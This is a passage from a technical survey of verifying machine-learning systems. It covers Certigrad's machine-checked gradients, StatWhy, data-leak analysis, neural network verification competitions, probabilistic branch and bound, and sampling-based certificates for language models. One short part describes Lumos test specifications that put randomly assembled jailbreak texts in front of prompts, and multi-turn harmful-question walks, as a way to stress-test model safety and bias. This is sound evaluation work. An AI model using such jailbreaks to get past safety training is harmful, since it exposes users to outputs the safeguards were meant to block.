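Two earlier published analyses of continuity were unsound. One assumed that if functions are continuous in each input separately, combining them preserves this property. The function f(x, y) = xy/(x² + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0, shows why that fails. If either input is held at 0, f is 0 everywhere, so there is no jump at the origin. But setting both inputs to t gives 1/2 for every t except 0, where the value is 0.

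### Certigrad and machine-checked training

Selsam and colleagues went further and proved an entire gradient computation correct. Their system, Certigrad, is written in Lean, the proof assistant later used for SampCert. They describe it as the first use of machine-checked proof in developing a machine-learning system.

A small example shows how the work proceeds. The softplus function is ln(1 + eˣ), and a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). This looks reasonable, always lies between 0 and 1, and gives the correct value of 1/2 at x = 0. When the programmer tries to prove it correct, Lean applies the rules of differentiation and stops at the goal

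1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

Nobody can prove this, because it is false for every x except 0. The right-hand side is the derivative the programmer should have written.

Certigrad's main theorem is that the gradient computed from random samples by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, equals, on average, the true gradient of the expected loss, even if the network includes random steps. The theorem holds for every network that meets certain conditions. One is that derivatives and integrals can be swapped, which was not true for the uniform guide. A separate automated procedure proved that a particular variational autoencoder meets all the conditions.

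Selsam and colleagues proved a slow, simple version correct and then proved a faster version equivalent to it. The faster code was short but contained two errors, and the failed proof attempts showed how to fix both. The proof also revealed conditions missing from the specification, such as the requirement that every node in the network have a unique identifier.

To save time, Selsam and colleagues assumed standard mathematical facts as axioms instead of proving them. This is risky, because a single false axiom can make every statement provable. For example, if x/x = 1 for all x, including zero, then

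0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

Their first axioms did leave out conditions on integrals. Adding them later required changes to the theorem but none to the program.

During training on MNIST, the autoencoder's loss fell at the same rate as in Google's TensorFlow library, but each pass through the data took 7% longer than in TensorFlow. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the running program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library, Eigen, for matrix operations. A correct gradient also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good model.

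More recent work in Lean covers the network as well as its gradient. *TorchLean* (2026) lets users write models in a PyTorch-like style and translates them into a computation graph with a precise mathematical meaning. Execution, differentiation and verification all refer to this graph, which guards against a certificate that is valid for the wrong network, for example because exporting the model changed how it pads the edges of an image. TorchLean accepts results from outside tools only after checking them against the same graph. Work on verified gradients also continues, for example in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026).

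### Machine-checked learning theory

Correct training code does not guarantee that the model will work on new data. Learning theory provides such guarantees for simple classes of models, and researchers have checked several of the proofs in Lean and in Coq, another proof assistant. These include proofs of PAC learnability and of generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between a model's error on its training sample and its error under D.

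Learning an income cut-off is a typical case. Suppose applicants repay exactly when their income is at least some unknown amount c. The learner sets its cut-off at the lowest income of anyone in the sample who repaid, so it errs only on applicants between c and the learned cut-off. The error is at most 1% if at least one sampled applicant falls in the band of incomes just above c that contains 1% of applicants. The chance that n independent applicants all miss this band is 0.99ⁿ, which is below 5% for n = 299. The result holds for every distribution D of incomes.

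A proof assistant would reject this proof because it assumes that some band starting at c contains exactly 1% of applicants, which is false if half of all applicants earn exactly c. Taking the shortest band starting at c that contains *at least* 1% of applicants fixes this. If a sampled applicant falls in that band, even at its upper end, the learner can err only on incomes in the band strictly below that end, and at most 1% of applicants have such incomes.

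A formal proof must also represent the learner's random choices. One approach, reparameterisation, treats a random program as an ordinary function whose inputs are random numbers drawn at the start. For example, a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes μ + σz, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Researchers used this approach to verify a PAC learning result and to prove that the null model in a Bayesian hypothesis test satisfies demographic parity. The null model is the hypothetical model that the test compares with the data, so the parity proof does not show that any real lender's decisions are fair.

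### The conditions of a statistical test

Correct code for a statistical test can also give a wrong answer. For example, a t-test of whether the mean income of applicants is still 56,000 returns a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data if the mean has not changed. The standard derivation assumes that incomes in the population are normally distributed.

*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) presents a tool that checks whether a programmer has stated the requirements of the statistical tests a program calls. The programmer writes the assumptions in a `requires` clause and the conclusion in an `ensures` clause. StatWhy then uses automatic solvers to prove that the assumptions meet each test's requirements and that the conclusion follows. In the paper's first example, the programmer states only that the data come from a normally distributed population,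 and StatWhy rejects the program until the programmer adds the missing requirements.

The tool also records every test the program runs because, as with the lender's twenty bad models, repeated testing makes a misleading result likely. If the program runs several tests but reports only the smallest p-value, as if it came from a single test, the record does not support the reported result.

StatWhy cannot prove that the population is normal. Tests for normality examine the sample, so the analyst has to state the population's normality as an assumption. An analyst who writes a false assumption still gets a valid proof. The normality requirement can also be stricter than necessary. The toy lender's flat income ranges violate it, but a t-test works well on such data if the sample is large. StatWhy also assumes that the test functions themselves are correct. Kawamoto and colleagues plan to verify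 these functions too, but expect rules of thumb such as minimum sample sizes to be difficult because they have no mathematical proof.

*Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) builds a hypothesis test into its logic. Its rules can be used to prove that a random process is trustworthy if its observed frequencies are close enough to the intended probabilities. A supposedly fair coin that lands heads 30 times in 100 tosses would fail at the usual 95% level, which allows roughly 40 to 60 heads.

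### Test data that leak into training

The statistical certificate for the lender's model required someone to fix the model before drawing the test sample. A program can break this condition without any obvious error, as in this five-line pipeline:

```
data = read("applicants.csv")
scaled = standardise(data)
train, test = split(scaled)
model = fit(train)
score = evaluate(model, test)
```

The second line subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It computes both from all the rows, including those that later become test data. A static analysis can detect this by tracking which original rows may influence each value.

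| Line | What the analysis records |
|---|---|
| `read` | each row depends only on itself |
| `standardise` | each row now depends on all rows |
| `split` | each training row still depends on all rows, including the test rows |
| `fit` | the model depends on the test rows |
| `evaluate` | the test rows have already influenced the model, so the analysis reports a leak |

The fix is to split the data first, compute the means and standard deviations from the training rows alone, and use them to scale both parts. The model then no longer depends on the test rows. The scaled test rows do depend on the training rows, but this is harmless.

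The analysis detects that information can flow from the test data to the model, but it does not measure how much this matters. With thousands of applicants, a leaked mean will barely change the score. If the second line instead selected the attributes that best predict repayment, the effect could be large, as it was for the majority vote over coin-toss attributes.

Some leaks are in the data and not in the code. If the same applicant appears twice in the file, one copy may end up in each part. A column that counts debt-collection calls reveals who defaulted, although the lender won't have that information when someone applies. Tracking how rows flow through the program detects neither problem.

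All these proofs also take the assumption about D as given. The cut-off theorem holds for every D, but only if new applicants come from the same D as the sample. GuBPI's bounds are correct for the pedestrian program even if real pedestrians walk differently from the simulated ones. If the lowest incomes are missing from the lender's file, a leak-free pipeline with verified code will still produce a misleading demographic parity ratio.

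## Bounding a neural network's behaviour under a given input distribution

The toy lender's approval rates required only one subtraction and one division because its rule was a single cut-off on income. A trained neural network combines many inputs in a way that rarely allows such a simple calculation. To get a guaranteed bound on its approval rate, a tool has to search systematically through the possible applicants. The search methods come from ordinary network verification, which doesn't involve probabilities.

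### Bounding the output on a box

A network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a simple function to them, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A typical verification task is to check whether the output stays on the right side of a threshold when each input can take any value in a given range. These ranges form a rectangle when there are two inputs and a region called a box when there are more.

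Interval arithmetic bounds a network's output by carrying the input ranges through the network one operation at a time. Suppose a network approves an applicant if ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.1) ≥ 1, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If x₁ is between 0.75 and 1 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.75, the sum inside the ReLU is between 1.15 and 1.65. ReLU leaves this range unchanged, so the network approves every applicant in these ranges. If both inputs are between 0.5 and 1, the output is between 0.9 and 1.9. This range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

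Interval arithmetic is inconclusive on that box because the box contains both approved and refused applicants, but it can also be inconclusive because its bounds are loose. The bounds can be loose because interval arithmetic ignores that two quantities may depend on the same input. Suppose a network computes ReLU(v) − v/2, where v is between −1 and 1. The true output is between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic subtracts a range of −0.5 to 0.5 from a range of 0 to 1 and gets −0.5 to 1.5.

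Linear bound propagation avoids much of this looseness by bounding each quantity between two linear functions instead of two numbers. For v between −1 and 1, ReLU(v) is at least v/2 and at most (v + 1)/2. Subtracting v/2 from both bounds shows that ReLU(v) − v/2 lies between 0 and 0.5, which is its exact range. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, propagates linear bounds backwards through all the layers. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

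If the bounds are still inconclusive, the tool splits the box and tries again, because bounds are usually tighter on smaller boxes. This is called branch and bound:

1. Take a box from the list, which at first contains only the original one.
2. Bound the output on it.
3. If the property holds throughout the box, remove the box. If the property fails throughout, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the box in two, put both halves on the list, and return to step 1.

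When the list is empty, the property holds for every input. A tool can also split on the sign of a value inside the network, such as v in the example, because ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero. This is often better for image classifiers, which have too many inputs to split one by one.

### What ordinary verification can do in 2026

The yearly competition between neural network verification tools grew from seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives some examples from 2026.

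| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | steering advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP | classifying sentences already turned into numbers | 4,000 | 30 |
| ViT | classifying small photographs with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR100 | classifying small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | generating road images and checking them | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
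| VGGNet16 | classifying large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The next three tools settled 92%, 79% and 78%.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of questions. Nearly a third of the questions come from safeNLP, whose networks have only two layers. A deliberately simple baseline, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, settled 46%. The regions can be tiny. One benchmark about indoor robots allows the camera to move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and some of the 18 questions for VGGNet16 allow only one pixel to change.

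A harder test used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 questions unanswered, including 14% of those about one network. That network classified 85% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove only 60% robust, meaning that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not cause a misclassification.

Ladner and colleagues also count incorrect results: 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one for the winner. The count includes missing counterexamples, so a tool with incorrect results did not necessarily prove a false claim. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. SobolBox is unsound by design, as its developer acknowledges, because it can report that a property holds after a search finds no violation.

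The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program can check. If a tool wrongly claims that a property holds, the error is found only when another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. One benchmark therefore contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Vibecheck, which came second, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The competition recorded no incorrect results for it, which is good evidence that its answers are correct, but weaker evidence than a checkable proof for each one.

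Rounding also causes problems here, as it did for privacy noise. The tools usually reason about exact arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point, so an input whose output is close to the threshold can count as a violation in one program and not in another. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples outside the stated input box. If a counterexample misses the output threshold by at most 0.0001, they give points to the tool that found it but do not use it to penalise another tool's proof.

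### Adding up the probabilities of boxes

A proof of demographic parity needs the probability that the network approves an applicant, not a guarantee that it approves every applicant. Boxes can bound this probability too. The total probability of the boxes where the network approves everyone is a lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes where it refuses everyone is an upper bound.

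Suppose the two inputs of the tiny network are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It approves applicants with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1. They form a triangle with two sides of length 0.9, so the true approval rate is 0.9²/2 = 0.405. Cutting the square of possible inputs into equal boxes and applying interval arithmetic to each gives these bounds:

| Grid | Approved boxes | Refused boxes | Undecided boxes | Bounds on the approval rate |
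|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| 8 × 8 | 21 | 28 | 15 | 0.33 to 0.56 |

Only boxes that touch or cross the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.1 remain undecided, so only these need splitting. If we start with the whole square and repeatedly cut undecided boxes into quarters, we reach the resolution of a 256 × 256 grid with 1,833 box checks instead of 65,536. The bounds then differ by 0.007.

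D affects only the probabilities of the boxes, not the verdicts on them. If next year's values of x₁ fall into the four quarters of its range with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, reusing the verdicts from the 4 × 4 grid gives bounds of 0.275 and 0.75 without analysing the network again.

FairSquare, an early tool of this kind, looks for boxes using an exact solver for logical formulas, which requires a lot of computation. The neural networks in its benchmark had only one or two neurons in their hidden layer.

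### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replace that solver with the faster methods of ordinary network verification. Their algorithm, PV, accepts any property of the form

f(p₁, …, pₖ) ≥ 0, where pᵢ = Pr[gᵢ(x, M(x)) ≥ 0].

Each gᵢ describes an event involving the input x and the network's output M(x), and f combines the probabilities of these events. For demographic parity, there are four events:

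- p₁: the applicant is disadvantaged and M approves.
- p₂: the applicant is disadvantaged.
- p₃: the applicant is advantaged and M approves.
- p₄: the applicant is advantaged.

The property is then p₁p₄/(p₂p₃) − 0.8 ≥ 0. If 30% of applicants are disadvantaged, and the lender approves 45% of them and 60% of the others, the four probabilities are 0.135, 0.3, 0.42 and 0.7, and the ratio is again 0.75.

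PV often doesn't need to compute these values exactly. If it has computed p₂ and p₄ exactly but has only bounded p₁ between 0.13 and 0.14 and p₃ between 0.41 and 0.43, the ratio must be between 0.705 and 0.797. The upper bound is below 0.8, so the model fails and the search can stop.

For each probability, PV starts with one box that contains all possible inputs, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats these steps:

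1. Select a batch of undecided boxes, taking the most probable ones first.
2. Use CROWN to bound g on each of them.
3. If g is never negative on a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If g is always negative, subtract it from the upper bound. Remove the box in either case.
4. Put the current bounds on all the probabilities into f, using interval arithmetic. If this settles the sign of f, stop.
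5. Otherwise, split the remaining boxes in the batch along one input each.

PV splits a numerical range in the middle and a category such as occupation into "teacher" and "not a teacher". If a range has no upper end, PV repeatedly cuts at twice the lower end, so the unbounded piece soon has very little probability. To choose which input to split, PV tries each one and estimates the improvement in the bounds with interval arithmetic, which gives looser bounds than CROWN but takes less computation.

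The method requires an input distribution D for which a formula gives the probability of any box. Distributions with independent attributes qualify, as do mixtures of simple distributions, and Bayesian networks, which describe each attribute's distribution given a few others. Correlated normal variables do not qualify directly, but they are a linear transformation of independent ones, so PV can treat the transformation as an extra first layer of the network and split the independent variables instead.

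PV is sound whenever its bounds on the network's output are valid, because every box it counts is then wholly good or wholly bad. Completeness also requires that the output bounds become exact as a box shrinks to a point, that PV eventually select every box with positive probability, and that it keep splitting every input. The splitting rule that worked best in the experiments does not guarantee the last condition, but a variant that regularly splits the longest side does and is about as fast.

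The problem must also meet two conditions. First, f must not be exactly zero. If the true demographic parity ratio is exactly 0.8, for example, the bounds keep closing in on 0.8 from both sides and PV never reaches a verdict. Second, inputs on the boundary, where g is zero, must have probability zero. Boetius and colleagues consider both conditions mild because a tiny change to the thresholds restores them. Their method does not account for floating-point errors in the probability calculations, although they say it could be extended to do so.

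### How fast it is

On FairSquare's benchmark, PV solved four problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. On the problems that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

A larger test used the aircraft-collision networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs. Boetius and colleagues took 25 reference situations, let two of the inputs vary by up to 5% of their full range, and bounded the probability of each of the five possible pieces of advice. These 125 problems took an average of 21 seconds each. The reported average for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool, was 33 minutes on more powerful hardware.

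The comparison is not quite direct, because SpaceScanner's code is not public and the reference situations were a new random selection. These details are unlikely to explain such a large difference. However, the 21 seconds are for a problem in which only two inputs vary.

In another experiment, all five inputs were uniformly distributed over the ranges in a standard safety property. The table shows PV's bounds on the probability of a violation after different running times, along with the exact probability computed by another tool, ProVe_SLR.

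| Network | Exact value, with time taken | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

The early bounds are enough for many purposes. Someone who needs to show that network 4,3 violates the property less than 3% of the time can stop after ten seconds. A third tool, which uses sampling, took 65 seconds to give an upper bound of 3.61% for this network with 99.9% confidence. PV's bound is tighter and holds with certainty. Sampling tools have the advantage when there are many more inputs.

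Boetius and colleagues built the MiniACSIncome benchmark from US census data to find where PV reaches its limit. A neural network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the property to verify is demographic parity between the sexes. The smallest version of the benchmark uses only the person's sex as input, and the largest adds seven more attributes, including age, education and weekly working hours. The input distribution D is a Bayesian network fitted to the data.

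All the attributes are discrete, so a program can also run the network on every combination of their values and add up the probabilities. There are two combinations with one attribute, 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Enumeration was faster than PV with up to three attributes and slower with four or more. PV solved each version with up to seven attributes in less than 30 minutes, but it did not solve the eight-attribute version within an hour.

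These times come from a desktop computer without a graphics processor, so better hardware would shorten them. But if each new attribute multiplies the work several times, a machine ten times as fast might handle only one or two more attributes in the same time.

Network size mattered much less. With four attributes, the run time hardly changed between networks of 10 neurons and networks of 10,000. PV's work depends mainly on how complicated the boundary between "yes" and "no" is, and a larger network need not have a more complicated one. The larger networks in this test probably did not, because four attributes are too few for a large network to predict better than a small one. The result therefore shows that having many neurons does not in itself make PV slow, but it is little evidence about large networks that use their capacity.

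### Cutting along the boundary

In the tiny network, halving every side is inefficient because the boundary runs diagonally through the square, and good cuts would follow it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find such cuts for inputs that follow a multivariate normal distribution. A "hull" is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes of that distribution, which makes its probability easy to compute.

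The method takes the most probable undecided hull and runs the network on random points inside it. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, it draws more points and favours those whose outputs lie close to the safety threshold. It then fits a regression tree, which splits the hull using tests such as "is x₃ below 0.4?" to separate points with different outputs. The resulting pieces become the new hulls, and CROWN checks each of them.

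The samples affect only where the cuts go. An unlucky sample leads to poor cuts and wide bounds, but not to a false result, because the bounds include only hulls that CROWN has proved wholly safe or wholly unsafe.

On nine of the aircraft-collision networks, the new method took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076 between its bounds on the probability of safety. An earlier tool, ProbStar, had a wider gap on every network, between 0.046 and 0.120, and took longer. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of them, but the version tested always split the longest side. Boetius and colleagues used a different rule in their experiments, so this result does not show that the new method beats PV.

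The method does less well on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. Four tests checked whether the rocket corrects a dangerous tilt. The method finished in 13 to 34 seconds and left gaps of 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65. A gap of 0.65 is nearly useless, although ProbStar's was wider, at 0.72. The method did not refine hulls with a probability below 0.001, so a longer run could narrow the gaps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case their method still scales poorly with the number of dimensions.

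### When the dependence between inputs is unknown

PV and the hull method both need the joint distribution of the inputs. A lender may know how incomes and debts are each distributed, perhaps from two separate surveys, without knowing how the two vary together. If the lender assumes they are independent, the resulting proof may not hold for the actual joint distribution.

In the tiny network, suppose we know only that x₁ and x₂ are each uniform between 0 and 1. If x₂ is always 1 − x₁, their sum is always 1 and the network approves nobody. If instead x₂ = x₁ when x₁ is below 0.1 and x₂ = 1.1 − x₁ otherwise, both inputs are still uniform, but the network approves 90% of applicants. It cannot approve more, because it rejects anyone with x₁ below 0.1, whatever x₂ is. The approval rate can therefore be anything from 0% to 90%, and it is 40.5% if the inputs are independent.

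A tool can compute such ranges from a belief structure over intervals, which assigns each interval a probability without specifying how that probability is spread inside it. Among all assignments of probability to the boxes that agree with what is known about each input, the tool finds one with the least probability in approved boxes and one with the most outside refused boxes. These are linear optimisation problems, which computers solve well if there are not too many boxes.

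With four equal intervals per input, the bounds for the tiny network are 0 and 1, because four undecided boxes along a diagonal can hold all the probability. With 20 intervals, the upper bound falls to 0.95, and finer intervals bring it closer to 0.9. The lower bound stays at 0 however fine the intervals are, because raising it requires data on how the inputs occur together under D.

### Why exact probabilities are hard

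Even for small networks, computing the exact probability can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", and let each variable be 0 for false or 1 for true. A network can compute the value of "a or b" as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

which is 0 if both variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. It can treat "not-a or c" in the same way, with 1 − a in place of a. Adding up the two values gives 2 exactly when the whole formula is true.

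Now let D make all eight combinations of 0s and 1s equally likely. Four of them satisfy the formula, so the sum reaches 2 with probability 4/8. The same construction works for any number of variables and clauses. With 100 variables, multiplying the exact probability by 2¹⁰⁰ gives the number of solutions.

Computer scientists call the class of such counting problems #P, and a problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P. Nobody knows an algorithm that counts a formula's solutions in time polynomial in the formula's size. Such an algorithm would also decide whether a formula has any solution, which would prove P = NP, and most researchers think P = NP is false. Boetius and colleagues note that the exact problem is #P-hard even when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

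Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case and don't determine which problems tools can solve in practice. A trained credit model, for example, is unlikely to encode a difficult logical puzzle. Even so, the exact calculations for the aircraft networks took between 4 and 13 hours with only five inputs, which is a good reason to settle for bounds.

### Why images and text are out of reach

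The number of undecided boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. If we cut each of d inputs into n pieces, we get n^d boxes, and a boundary typically crosses on the order of n^(d−1) of them. With ten pieces per input, it crosses about ten boxes for two inputs and 100 million for nine. Choosing the cuts well reduces these numbers, and inputs that hardly affect the output need no cuts, but an image classifier usually depends on a large share of its pixels. Cutting each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph once gives more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes.

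The competition's tools can verify classifiers for such photographs, but only for one small box of inputs at a time. In the ViT benchmark, for example, they check whether the classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255. If pixel values were uniform between 0 and 1, a box of that size would have a probability of about (2/255)³⁰⁷², or 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸, so proving it safe would raise the lower bound by a negligible amount.

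Real photographs are far from uniformly distributed, but this hardly helps, because two different photographs almost never agree to within 1/255 in every pixel. Even a million boxes around known photographs would contain almost none of the probability of new ones. PV also requires the probability that a real photograph falls in each box it counts, and no formula exists for that probability.

A generative model partly solves this problem. Like the linear transformation for correlated bell curves, it can become the first part of the network, so that the tool splits the generator's few random inputs instead of the pixels. The competition's cGAN benchmark already has this form. Its generator turns five numbers into a road image with a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The benchmark's existing questions cover small ranges of these five numbers.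 Given a distribution over the numbers, one could in principle apply PV to the same networks.

The bound would apply to the images the generator produces, so someone would have to show that these resemble real ones, as with the computed fog and slanted digits. Generators that produce varied, realistic photographs also tend to have hundreds or thousands of random inputs, which brings back the original problem.

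Text poses similar difficulties. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Splitting the inputs by whether the first word is *loan* makes little progress, because the network's output for a sentence rarely depends on one word alone. The safeNLP benchmark instead represents each sentence as an embedding, a list of 30 numbers. Each box encloses the embeddings of several rewordings of one sentence, and the tool proves that a small classifier assigns the same class to every point in the box.

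Most points in such a box correspond to no sentence, and the proof does not cover rewordings whose embeddings lie outside the box. The proof also leaves out the much larger language model that computes the embeddings. Turning these boxes into a guaranteed bound requires the total probability of all sentences whose embeddings fall in each box. A language model can compute the probability of a single sentence, but summing the probabilities of 10⁸⁰ sentences is infeasible. Sampling avoids the sum but gives only a statistical certificate.

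## Certificates from sampling, for language models and other large models

Producing a statistical certificate only requires running the model and judging its replies, so the approach works for models of any size, even if the owner keeps the parameters secret. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound".

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot, built on a language model, to answer applicants' questions. It must not promise anyone a loan before the lender has made a decision. The lender can certify it in four steps:

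1. Write D as a program that generates prompts. It might pick a question template, an income, a loan amount and an occupation at random, and sometimes add a plea for a quick answer.
2. Define a check that gives each reply a pass or a fail.
3. Draw n independent prompts, run the chatbot on each, and count the failures, k.
4. Compute an interval for the failure rate from n and k.

The usual choice for the last step is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) defines it as the set of rates that a two-sided binomial test would not reject. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have probability δ/2. If only an upper bound matters, it can use all of δ. This one-sided calculation gave the lender a bound of 0.994% from 300 samples with no failures.

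Now suppose 3 of 300 replies contain a promise. If the true rate is p, the probability of at most three failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸ + 4,455,100p³(1 − p)²⁹⁷.

The probability of seeing so few failures falls to 5% when the true failure rate p is about 2.6%. The lender can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2.6%, although the observed rate is 1%. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

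The method is called exact because it uses the binomial probabilities directly. The common bell-curve approximation would give an interval from −0.1% to 2.1% for the same data, and an interval of zero width if there were no failures. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the actual coverage is often higher, so its intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

### The cost of rare failures

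The table shows roughly how many samples it takes to exclude a failure rate at 95% confidence.

| Rate to exclude | Samples if none fail | Samples if three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 78,000 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 7.8 million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only increases the required number of prompts from 3.0 million to 6.9 million. The test needs this many mainly because the failure rate it must rule out is so low. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) reports that a certificate from 250 prompts takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that pace, three million prompts would take between 83 and 167 days, though more hardware would shorten this. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day could fail ten times a day.

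Rare failures also make the lower end of the interval useless. A model that fails once in a million replies shows no failures in 1,000 samples 99.9% of the time, and the interval then starts at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of Clopper–Pearson intervals for language models. Proving that a model *can* produce a harmful reply, and establishing how likely it is to do so, may require a different method.

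### Writing a distribution over prompts

Chaudhary, Singh and their co-authors have written several specifications for language models. Their work on knowledge uses a knowledge graph, a network whose points represent things, such as drugs and diseases, and whose labelled links represent relations, such as "treats". To generate a question, a program picks a drug at random, then picks a disease the drug treats and another for which the drug is dangerous, and inserts both diseases into a question template. The model has to name the drug.

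The prompt also contains a text about each item, so the task is mainly to read and combine information. In the harder version, the program shuffles these texts and adds distractors, which are texts about items that have similar relations but are not the answer. The model chooses from a list of options, so a simple text comparison can check its reply.

Nine specifications were for a medical graph and 50 for a graph of general knowledge from Wikipedia. Each certificate used 250 prompts and had a confidence level of 95%. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a correct answer for some of the models.

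| Model | General, plain | General, distractors | Medical, plain | Medical, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

Distractors lowered the results for every model. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.88 on a fixed set of plain general knowledge questions, like those in ordinary benchmarks, compared with an upper bound of 0.74 with distractors. The bounds separate the two large models from the small ones on general knowledge, but not from each other.

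These averages are summaries, not certificates, because the 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately. The models date from 2024, and a certificate covers only the version tested. A paper on the method, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), has since passed peer review.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, turn this approach into a programming language. A Lumos program samples parts of a graph, turns them into prompts, runs the model, and passes the results to a chosen statistical method. The language can express two earlier specifications from the same group:

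- *Safety in conversations.* The points of the graph are questions that invite harmful answers, and links connect related questions. The program walks along the links and asks three questions in a row. The model passes if a judge finds all three replies safe.
- *Bias.* The program builds two prompts that differ only in, for example, the gender of an engineer. It puts the same randomly assembled jailbreak, a text meant to bypass the model's safety training, in front of both. The model passes if a classifier finds no relevant difference between the replies.

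The judge must assess each reply without access to earlier ones, and it must not change during the test. Otherwise the samples may not be independent, as the interval assumes they are.

A new specification covers models that read images. It uses Scenic, the language for road scenes, to generate pictures from a simulated car. Each certificate is based on 200 samples. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL answered correctly with a probability between 0.78 and 0.88 in clear weather, but only between 0.03 and 0.10 in heavy rain.

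Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety risk, which seems too strong. The road was always clear for the turn, so the check counted every "no" as a failure. In one of these failures, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, which the paper elsewhere describes as more cautious than necessary. A failure in the braking test is more worrying, because another model, Llava, replied that the road was clear when there was a barrier ahead. Llava's bounds for that test were 0.19 to 0.30 in clear weather and, oddly, 0.58 to 0.71 in heavy rain.

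According to *Lumos*, major companies have already adopted statistical certification. The paper cites Amazon's 2025 technical report on its Nova 2 models. A joint research centre of Amazon and the University of Illinois helped fund the work.

### Bounds over every possible reply

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its possible replies therefore form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. For some properties, a tool can use this tree to bound the probability of a bad reply to a given prompt without sampling.

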